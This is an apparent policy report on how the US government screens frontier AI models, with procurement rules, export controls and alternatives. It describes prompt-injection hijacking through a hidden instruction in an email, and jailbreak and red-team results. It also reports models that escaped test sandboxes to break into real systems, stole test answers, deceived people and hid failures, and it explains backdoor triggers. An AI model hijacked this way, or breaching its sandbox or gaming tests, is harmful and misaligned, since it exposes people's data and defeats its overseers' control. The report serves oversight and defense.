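The government can also exclude a model for political reasons, as it did in early 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

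The order applied to agencies that had no part in the dispute. If the benefits agency had used Claude to summarize letters, it would have had to find a replacement and repeat much of the testing and authorization for the new model, even though nobody had proposed using that service for surveillance or weapons.

GSA's first draft came out soon afterward. It would have required companies to license their AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the company's own policies. The timing and wording suggest that the dispute influenced the draft. GSA retreated from the broad license in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

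In practice, the exclusion didn't last everywhere. Nextgov reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June amid the supply-chain dispute, the same month that CISA got full access to Mythos. A civilian agency could therefore use an Anthropic model to look for security flaws while part of a military agency with far more hacking expertise could not.

The public dispute behind the "supply-chain risk" label was about who decides how the military may use a model, although the label sounds like the result of a security investigation. The government's own use of Mythos for cyber defense makes a purely technical explanation harder to believe. The June action against Fable 5 was taken for a different reason, which was that officials feared users could get around its safeguards. A benefits agency deciding whether to buy from Anthropic would need to know which kind of objection it faced.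 Norwood might persuade an agency to accept a security risk by adding protections, but it couldn't settle a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

### When an approved model changes

The model an agency tests may not be the one it uses a year later. Developers often change models and retire old ones, and a new version can give different answers about the same pay slip.

GSA's clause requires Norwood to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions of a model side by side for at least 30 days before the old one is replaced, or 15 days for a minor version. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" doesn't guarantee access. If another company controls the retirement date, as Larkfield does here, Norwood must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it is available.

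Model developers can give short notice before retiring a model. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Suppose Larkfield gives 60 days' notice and Norwood takes a week to pass it on, which leaves the agency 53 days. If the new model is ready immediately, a 30-day test leaves 23 days to update the authorization and switch over. If the new model arrives only 20 days before the old one is retired, the agency can't complete the test in time.

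A change to a model is harder to catch when the model's name stays the same. Norwood must tell the agency within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers worse. If Larkfield alters the model on May 3 and Norwood doesn't identify the change until May 24, a notice on May 31 would be on time, but the agency would have used the worse model for four weeks.

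The agency can protect itself by keeping its 1,000 old applications and running them through the service regularly. The clause allows the government to run automated tests on the service in the form its staff use. If the score falls from 962 to 930, the agency can investigate without waiting for Norwood. It should also repeat the hijacking tests, because a model that reads handwriting better might be more likely to follow instructions hidden in a pay slip.

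Security fixes are an exception. If Larkfield releases a new version to close a serious vulnerability, keeping the old one for a 15-day comparison leaves the agency exposed. The agency would do better to run a short set of tests, switch quickly and finish the comparison afterward, with caseworkers checking more of the recommendations in the meantime. It can also suspend the service at any time, provided it still has enough staff who can read the pay slips themselves.

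## What can screening a model detect, and what does it miss?

Screening can show that a model has a dangerous skill or a weak defense, but not that it has neither, because testers see only what the model does during the test. Screening also does nothing about models that attackers download from developers who release them without US government review.

Testers look for three risks. An outsider might use a model to break into the benefits agency. An attacker might take control of the model the agency uses. Or a model might overstep its instructions with no attacker involved, as Anthropic's did when it submitted visa applications through a live State Department website.

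| Risk | What testers do | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps an attacker | Measure its hacking skill and see which harmful requests it refuses | Whether a more patient attacker could get more out of it |
| An attacker hijacks the agency's model | Hide instructions in material the model reads | Whether a new attack would work |
| The model oversteps its instructions | Give it long tasks with obstacles and read the record of what it did | Whether it would do something else in a rare or real situation |

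### Skill and refusals

Testers judge whether a model could help an attacker by measuring how well it can hack and how often it refuses. Developers put filters around their models to block suspicious requests, so testers turn the filters off to measure skill and back on to measure refusals. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tested American models this way in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared them with an open-weight Chinese model.

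GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards). But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step and stated no malicious purpose. A tester who had tried only the 30 requests would have thought the safeguards were fairly good.

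An earlier Chinese model did worse on the simpler test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Refusals matter less for open-weight models because anyone who runs one can remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for these models as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse them.

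### How an email can hijack an assistant

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's email and put any appointments in her calendar. The assistant can read her inbox, open her files and send messages in her name. One email seems to come from a landlord confirming an applicant's rent. In tiny, pale type below the rent figure, the sender tells the assistant to forward the five newest applications to an outside address and then delete the sent message.

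The caseworker would see only the rent figure. The model receives her request and the email together as text and cannot reliably tell which words come from someone it should obey. The attacker therefore needs neither her password nor an unpatched server. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it sends five people's records to a stranger and then gives the caseworker an accurate summary of her email.

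CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces agent hijacking to an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The ParcelDesk flaw was similar, since the server ran a file supplied by a stranger. ParcelDesk's maker could fix it by checking file names. It is hard to write an equally simple check for ordinary English, because many honest emails ask the reader to forward something.

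To test for hijacking, CAISI gives an agent an ordinary task and plants a malicious one in the invented emails or files it has to read. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent carries out the malicious task.

### What the hijacking tests found

The measured rate of successful hijacking depends heavily on how hard the testers try. In experiments published in January 2025, CAISI tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. Testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one worked 81 percent of the time.

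Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attack had an independent 57 percent chance on each try, almost all would succeed within 25 tries. The average reached only 80 percent, so some attacks must have kept failing through all 25 attempts. An agency would want to know which ones, because CAISI counted sending a harmless email and running a malicious program as one hijacking each.

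CAISI has since tested several Chinese models, but it measured hijacking in only some of its evaluations.

| Evaluation | Chinese models | Main American models for comparison | Hijacking result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | R1-0528, the most secure of the three, was 12 times likelier than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
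| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Not tested |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Not tested |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | GLM-5.2 resisted better than the other Chinese models but less well than the American ones |
| July 2026, with AISI | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Not tested |

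The DeepSeek evaluation covered 19 benchmarks, some of them private. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details. The "12 times" figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 60 percent against 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which gives some reason to question the choice of tests. CAISI's later praise for GLM-5.2 makes it less likely that its testers simply report what the department wants to hear.

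There is little evidence on how easily Kimi models can be hijacked. CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking's skills and censorship, while the US and UK governments concentrated on hacking when they assessed K3. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An agency can't infer from this how K3 would respond to a hijacking attempt like the landlord's email.

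The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 has the most recent comparison with leading American models, though newer American models have come out since. CAISI planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and task. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software to write new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, and the American closed models withstood even more.

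CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models with nothing added, as they would run if downloaded. The comparison is fair for an agency choosing between a finished service and a bare model, but it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would do behind good filters that the agency added itself.

People can also find attacks that software misses. In a public contest described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but succeeded far more often against some than others. More capable models weren't consistently safer, so the benefits agency can't judge a model's resistance to hijacking by its general ability. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant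 ones, while the reverse was less true.

These tests are good enough for comparing models, and NIST says CAISI has agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, a federal AI platform. But they aren't enough to decide that an assistant can safely read a stranger's email while it has permission to send out applicants' files. The agency could remove the assistant's permission to send files, or require the caseworker to approve each message. Either step protects her even from attacks that no tester has thought of.

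### Models that overstep, and tests that get out

If a model breaks a rule during a test, the tester has clear evidence that it can do so. Such evidence exists for models from both countries. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) describes agents running on Chinese models that deceived people, got around restrictions and hid their failures.

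Some of the best-documented cases come from tests meant to measure something else. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skill with safeguards reduced. The models could install software only through an internal server, but they used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped them, and OpenAI's security team noticed the activity separately.

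One of those models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Government officials had worked with OpenAI before the model's release, but no public record shows whether they saw any sign of such behavior. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own staff took weeks to notice a group of models swapping notes on how to cheat in tests that spring.

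OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, left them with access. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

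Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one. Four of the six involved the same exercise, so they didn't occur at random, but this estimate gives an idea of how easily a short review could miss rare behavior.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That persuasively explains how the models got online, because someone had left the connection open, but it explains less about what Claude Opus 4.7 did next. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real, but that recognition never led it to stop the attack.

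Government testers face the same danger. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and OpenAI both disclosed more cases on August 5. One agent faked identities to plant malicious software, and another broke into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that some of the unauthorized actions happened during a British government evaluation. If the NSA or CAISI tests a developer's strongest unreleased model with its safeguards off, a mistake in the setup could allow the model to carry out a real cyberattack during the review.

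CISA, the NSA and CAISI, under its new name, published guidance on such tests in October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed advice on securing test environments, and adds that Google and Meta had reported escapes too. The agencies tell developers to:

- build technical barriers into the test environment and monitor it from outside
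- look for hidden ways in which agents could leave notes or communicate
- write policies on when to shut down a test or a model
- invite independent auditors to check these controls
- involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project

They also warn against relying only on other AI systems as guards. Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies were doing almost exactly that because their tests produce more records than people can read. The guidance is voluntary. Much of it would have helped in Anthropic's case, where checking the internet connection before the test would have revealed the problem. It is less certain to stop a model that finds an unknown flaw in the barrier, as OpenAI's did, though outside monitoring might catch the escape sooner.

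### Why a clean result can mislead

A model may fail a test that it could have passed with more attempts, more computing power or a different prompt. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on the company network in one of ten attempts, so a tester who tried only once would have had a 90 percent chance of recording a failure. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview kept improving as testers gave it more computing power, even beyond the main budget they had set, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's work. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI left out a prompt supplied by the model's developer.

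Test scores can also be too high. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. On tests that included questions the developer couldn't have seen, CAISI (2026) found it closer to a model eight months old. A model may have been trained on public test questions. It may also cheat by stealing the answers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, in which case its score doesn't show that it can solve the problems. CAISI has written about cheating in agent evaluations on its research blog.

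A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, for example by following the rules during the test and breaking them later. In most of Anthropic's incidents, however, models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of an exercise. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that one of its planned actions would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and went ahead. A newer research model decided that its target was real and stopped.

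Either way, the model's behavior depended on how it interpreted its situation. If the benefits agency tests an assistant with 50 invented emails from people called John Doe, it may learn only how the assistant treats obviously invented emails. Old correspondence with the personal details changed would make a better test, and a sample of live work that a person checks would be better still.

Backdoors are harder to detect. A backdoor is hidden behavior that somebody has trained into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. Suppose a model recommends approval for any application containing one secret eight-character code. With 26 letters and ten digits, there are 36⁸ possible codes, or about 2.8 trillion, and the agency's 1,000 old applications almost certainly don't include the right one. The model would process them all correctly and pass. Having the weights wouldn't help much,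 because people can't read billions of numbers the way they read source code.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warned that Chinese models' behavior may differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This warning doesn't by itself prove that anyone has planted a backdoor. An American model could in principle have the same problem if a dishonest employee or an outsider tampered with its training data. The committees also note that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. An agency might therefore not know which model it needs to test.

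Even a sound test result can go out of date if the developer keeps changing the model. AISI reported that it tested Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. If Larkfield gives the government a version of its model on April 1 and keeps training it until the June 15 launch, customers may get a version that is better at hacking than the one officials reviewed.

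Giving a model new tools can change the risk even if the model itself stays the same. When the caseworker's assistant can only read email and write summaries, a successful hijacking produces a false summary. If the agency later connects it to the payment database, the same hidden instruction could make it send money to the wrong account. Earlier tests would not have covered that outcome, so the agency has to repeat its hijacking tests whenever it gives the assistant a new permission.

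### The models nobody reviews

Attackers don't have to use a model that the government has screened. In late September and early October, an intruder breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. According to Forkast, the security research group Unit 42 documented attackers choosing DeepSeek because its guardrails were the weakest.

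According to Axios, the US review covers only closed models, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for it. CAISI can test Kimi or GLM only after their developers make them available, and anyone may have a copy by the time it publishes a finding. The House committees put the cost of removing an open model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Open-weight models are getting close to the ones officials worry about most. On December 8, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking two simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the easier network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is too small to mean much. On the harder network,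 Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Kimi never refused, and each successful attack cost about $42.

In June, US officials effectively took Mythos 5 off the market until Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Six months later, people could download Kimi, which did as well on these tests and had no working safeguards. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-run agency. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed a harder exercise that both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed.

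### Does early review still buy time?

Supporters of early review can accept all this and still argue that a delay is valuable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models could do what the best closed ones had done four to seven months earlier. The institute calls this gap preparation time, because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before similar skills are available to everyone without the safeguards. But the gap was longer for most of 2025, at six to ten months.

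In theory, a four-month lag between Larkfield's model and an open-weight equivalent leaves enough time for repairs. Larkfield's trusted partners get its model on May 1, 2027. If the repair takes 67 days, as in the earlier calculation, users would be safe by July 7. An open-weight model four months behind the June 15 launch would arrive in mid-October, about 100 days after the repair. Attackers who got around the safeguards on Larkfield's own model would have only 22 days, from June 15 to July 7.

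Much of the preparation time is wasted, because many organizations patch more slowly than that and maintainers have fixed only a small share of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. Preparation time also helps only with flaws that somebody finds and fixes, so it doesn't protect the caseworker from the landlord's email.

Some people doubt that holding models back has achieved much. According to the research organization Epoch AI, they point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about open-weight models, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards and could close the accounts of people who misused it.

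The reply is strongest when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. AISI publishes many of its results, and Martin quotes a British assessment that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. An American hospital can read these findings and plan for them, but it can't read what the NSA learned from a covered frontier model. CISA is better placed, because its director is consulted on which models count as covered. If a review showed that a model could automate a kind of attack that used to need an expert, CISA could change its ratings for the flaws involved and shorten agencies' patching deadlines months before an open-weight model caught up. Neither CISA nor the White House has announced that a review has led to such a change.

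## What does screening cost, and what are the alternatives?

Pre-release review delays defenders' access to new tools and gives officials influence over AI companies that outsiders can't easily check. It does little to secure civilian networks directly, because it changes nothing on an agency's servers. The main proposals in Congress would make screening mandatory and put its rules in public law. They would help most against dangers that start inside AI companies and least against attackers using models they have already downloaded.

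### Delay

Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day window could make companies that rely on frontier models wait longer for new capabilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials told developers to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the test more useful, because customers get nearly the same version that officials saw, but it also delays the release of a finished product. The framework also reportedly limits access by the developer's own employees during the review. If so, Larkfield's engineers couldn't spend April using their new model to look for flaws in the company's own code.

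The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the order, offers a good partial answer. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), Theo Bearman argues that testers should get the full 30 days while the government also uses the model for defense. Bearman's colleague Jam Kraprayoon adds that giving a powerful model to a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team won't make the hospital secure.

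The delay matters more for ParcelDesk's maker, which has programmers who could act on the results at once. If the maker finds the flaw a month later, every agency and hospital that runs ParcelDesk gets the patch a month later.

### Secrecy and favoritism

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks, or see which firms helped shape the framework. In a September 9 letter, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

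Another problem is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, as Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a fault in one benchmark task made every model fail that task, a dangerous model might score below the threshold, and nobody outside the process would be able to notice.

The administration's best argument for not publishing the tasks is that doing so would help developers and attackers prepare for them. Liu's proposal avoids this problem by bringing in outside assessors who can work with classified material. They would come from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

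The extra check would take time and staff. Liu considers this manageable, but a week of outside assessment would take almost a quarter of a 30-day review. One of the suggested centers, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, also houses CERT/CC, which is reportedly already short of analysts.

The concern about favoritism is mainly about who gets a model early. Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide this themselves and often included their large customers. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating who could have the newest models, though a White House official said it doesn't approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give one political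 party's national committee a new model before an election and refuse it to the other party's. Nobody has reported anything like this happening.

Officials may well choose better than a company would, since they know which utilities foreign spies are targeting and have no sales to protect. But a utility can't tell whether it was passed over for a good reason. This is probably the easiest complaint about the framework to fix. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. For example, a rule that favored water systems serving more than 100,000 people would let a utility see whether it qualified, without revealing anything about the benchmark.

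### Can developers really refuse?

Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the lack of a mandate the order's main flaw, because a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that doesn't want to take part. The administration's supporters can reply that Trump had little choice, since another Just Security analysis argues that he couldn't lawfully have created mandatory licensing without invoking a statute that allowed it. The realistic alternative to a voluntary scheme in June was therefore probably no scheme.

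David Sacks reportedly raised objections before Trump signed the order. According to Hickok, he passed on industry concerns that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing.

Both objections can be right, because the government has more leverage over some developers than others. Larkfield has a lot to lose by refusing, since it keeps its model on its own servers, has foreign customers and may want federal contracts. Refusing would do very little harm to a foreign company that publishes its weights. The scheme may therefore put the most pressure on the developers who were most likely to cooperate anyway.

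### The export controls on Fable

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the guardrails and use the models to find zero-days and write working exploits. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

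On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), after Anthropic had added more safeguards. Anthropic planned to restore access the next day, so the public would have been without Fable for about 19 days.

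The version that came back was more restricted. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) notes that this version falls back on weaker models more often. This could be a lasting disadvantage for defenders, because when an analyst at the benefits agency asks Fable whether an attacker could break into a ParcelDesk server, her question may look just like an attacker's.

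The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally wasn't one. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce the power to control remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it didn't already have it. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it doesn't clearly justify cutting off an office worker in Canada.

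A customer with Canadian employees sued over the controls, but Lutnick lifted them after 18 days, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and weren't legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for what Lutnick did. If the warning was accurate, anyone with an account might have been able to use Fable to write exploits. Section 3 of the order gave officials no power to stop that. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress, one of the harshest critics, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

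Londoño concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but the Fable case doesn't quite show that. By Londoño's account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. So Anthropic had cooperated, and that didn't protect it. A company deciding whether to volunteer might find this more discouraging than a threat it could avoid by taking part.

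OpenAI had certainly seen what happened. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners instead of releasing it openly as planned. The Center for American Progress quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling this "bad news". OpenAI may have thought the request sensible, but it was in a poor position to refuse.

Officials have this leverage only because American developers control the servers that run their models. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but nobody can switch off downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

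Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI also wants legislation, because officials improvised with powers that Congress never designed for AI. Anthropic later circulated its own draft bill. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) says the bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

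### Do large developers gain?

In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, a scholar named Stout praises the order for not requiring a federal permit for every model, but warns that the review could come to favor established companies. Some review costs, such as lawyers and secure computers, don't depend on a company's size. If these costs total $2 million, they equal 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 4 percent for one with $50 million.

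Most small developers will never pay that, because their models fall below the threshold or have open weights. Nolan reports that some instead fear customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". A cautious contracting officer might choose a reviewed model even if no rule favors it, because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. The list of reviewed models is unpublished, so the officer would have to trust the seller's claim that a model had been reviewed.

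### Bills, auditors and the European model

The three main bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ mainly in who tests the models and how much a developer must do before release. The table compares them with the current framework, the European Union's AI Act and two kinds of checking that don't need a new law.

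| Approach | Who examines the model | Binding, and when | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present framework | The NSA and other agencies | No; up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nothing set out in the order |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Yes, if passed, but without federal safety standards | Government could block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Yes, if passed; developer needs approval before release | No release |
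| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, if passed; most measures start after 18 months | Commerce Secretary could block release |
| Auditors under the White House accord | A firm the developer hires | No; hire by December 31, 2026, with no date to finish | No penalty announced |
| Checks after adoption | The agency using the model | Some checks required; throughout use | Agency suspends or replaces the service |
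| EU AI Act | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | Yes; Commission could enforce from August 2, 2026 | Restriction, withdrawal or a fine |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. It used the same threshold as the state laws, 10²⁶ training operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would license private organizations to judge whether a very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this approach because detailed technical standards go out of date, and it keeps them out of the law.

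There is disagreement over whether private firms or government officials should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. It was discussing an earlier proposal that let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Such a rule is effective only if CAISI has enough staff to finish testing on time. The SAFE AI Act would need many more government testers than the other two bills.

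Ahead of any legislation, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Because the December deadline covers only hiring, a company could meet it and not receive its first audit until two years later. Each company also picks its own auditor and presumably pays for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that audits should be mandatory and independent.

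The European Commission has the strongest powers already in force. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, which avoids a fixed delay, but officials may not test a model until attackers already have it.

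A law also solves part of the secrecy problem, because anyone can read who it covers and what the regulator may do. Test results can still be confidential under any of these schemes. But a strong law is hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills have failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills formally have none.

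### What would these add for civilian agencies?

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about models that break out of tests. Evaluators would examine a model before its developer uses it internally, which is when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model under test again submitted visa applications to the State Department, its developer might have to pay for the cleanup, depending on whether a court treated the department as a third party. Good auditors could also help by checking that test environments are cut off from the internet.

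None of these measures would have stopped an attacker from running ARTEX with a cheap open model. MONITOR's licensing could keep an American model off the market until its safeguards improved, but attackers could use a different model. The July version of FRONTIER didn't limit its definition of a frontier model to closed models, but it could miss a smaller model that hacks well. The EU's rules cover the most capable open-weight models offered in Europe. The Commission could fine the developer of such a model or order it to stop distributing the model, which might delay the next version but wouldn't remove copies already in use.

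Checks after adoption help the benefits agency most directly. When its staff rerun their 1,000 old applications and plant new hijacking attempts in test emails, they test the service they actually use, with its current permissions. They can do this without Congress or the NSA. But these checks take staff time and protect the agency only from failures of its own AI tools.

### Screening or hardening?

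Suppose the government can hire 20 more security specialists, either to test models before release or to harden agencies' networks. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the choice depends on.

Suppose 100 civilian agencies face 1,000 AI-assisted attacks a year, spread evenly, and 300 of these attacks use models the government has reviewed. The 20 specialists could test every new model from the five or so leading developers. If their findings led to safeguards that stopped a tenth of the 300 attacks, testing would prevent 30 attacks. If the specialists instead spent the year hardening four agencies, which would face 40 attacks in total, and stopped half of them, they would prevent 20. Testing would prevent 10 more attacks because one good safeguard protects every agency at once.

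A second team of 20 would add much less by testing, because the first team has already tested the models. It could instead harden four more agencies and stop another 20 attacks. Hardening also carries over to the next year if staff maintain it, but next year's models will need new tests. If only 100 of the 1,000 attacks used reviewed models, even the first team would stop only ten by testing. That lower figure may be more accurate, given how often British officials see attackers using cheap open models.

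So there is a good argument for a small, skilled group of testers, but a weaker one for a large group while agencies still have unpatched servers. Testing can also protect state offices and hospitals that CISA has no power to command, a benefit the example leaves out. Hardening can protect them too when a software maker fixes its own product. At IAPS, Christopher Covino argues that federal policy should prioritize AI tools that help defenders find and fix unpatched software, bad settings and weak passwords.

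Congress can't simply reassign NSA testers to replace old databases, and developers pay part of the cost of a review. Screening competes with hardening most at CISA, which is short of staff and has to help with the review as well. That work leaves its analysts less time to rate the vulnerabilities that agencies now have three days to fix.
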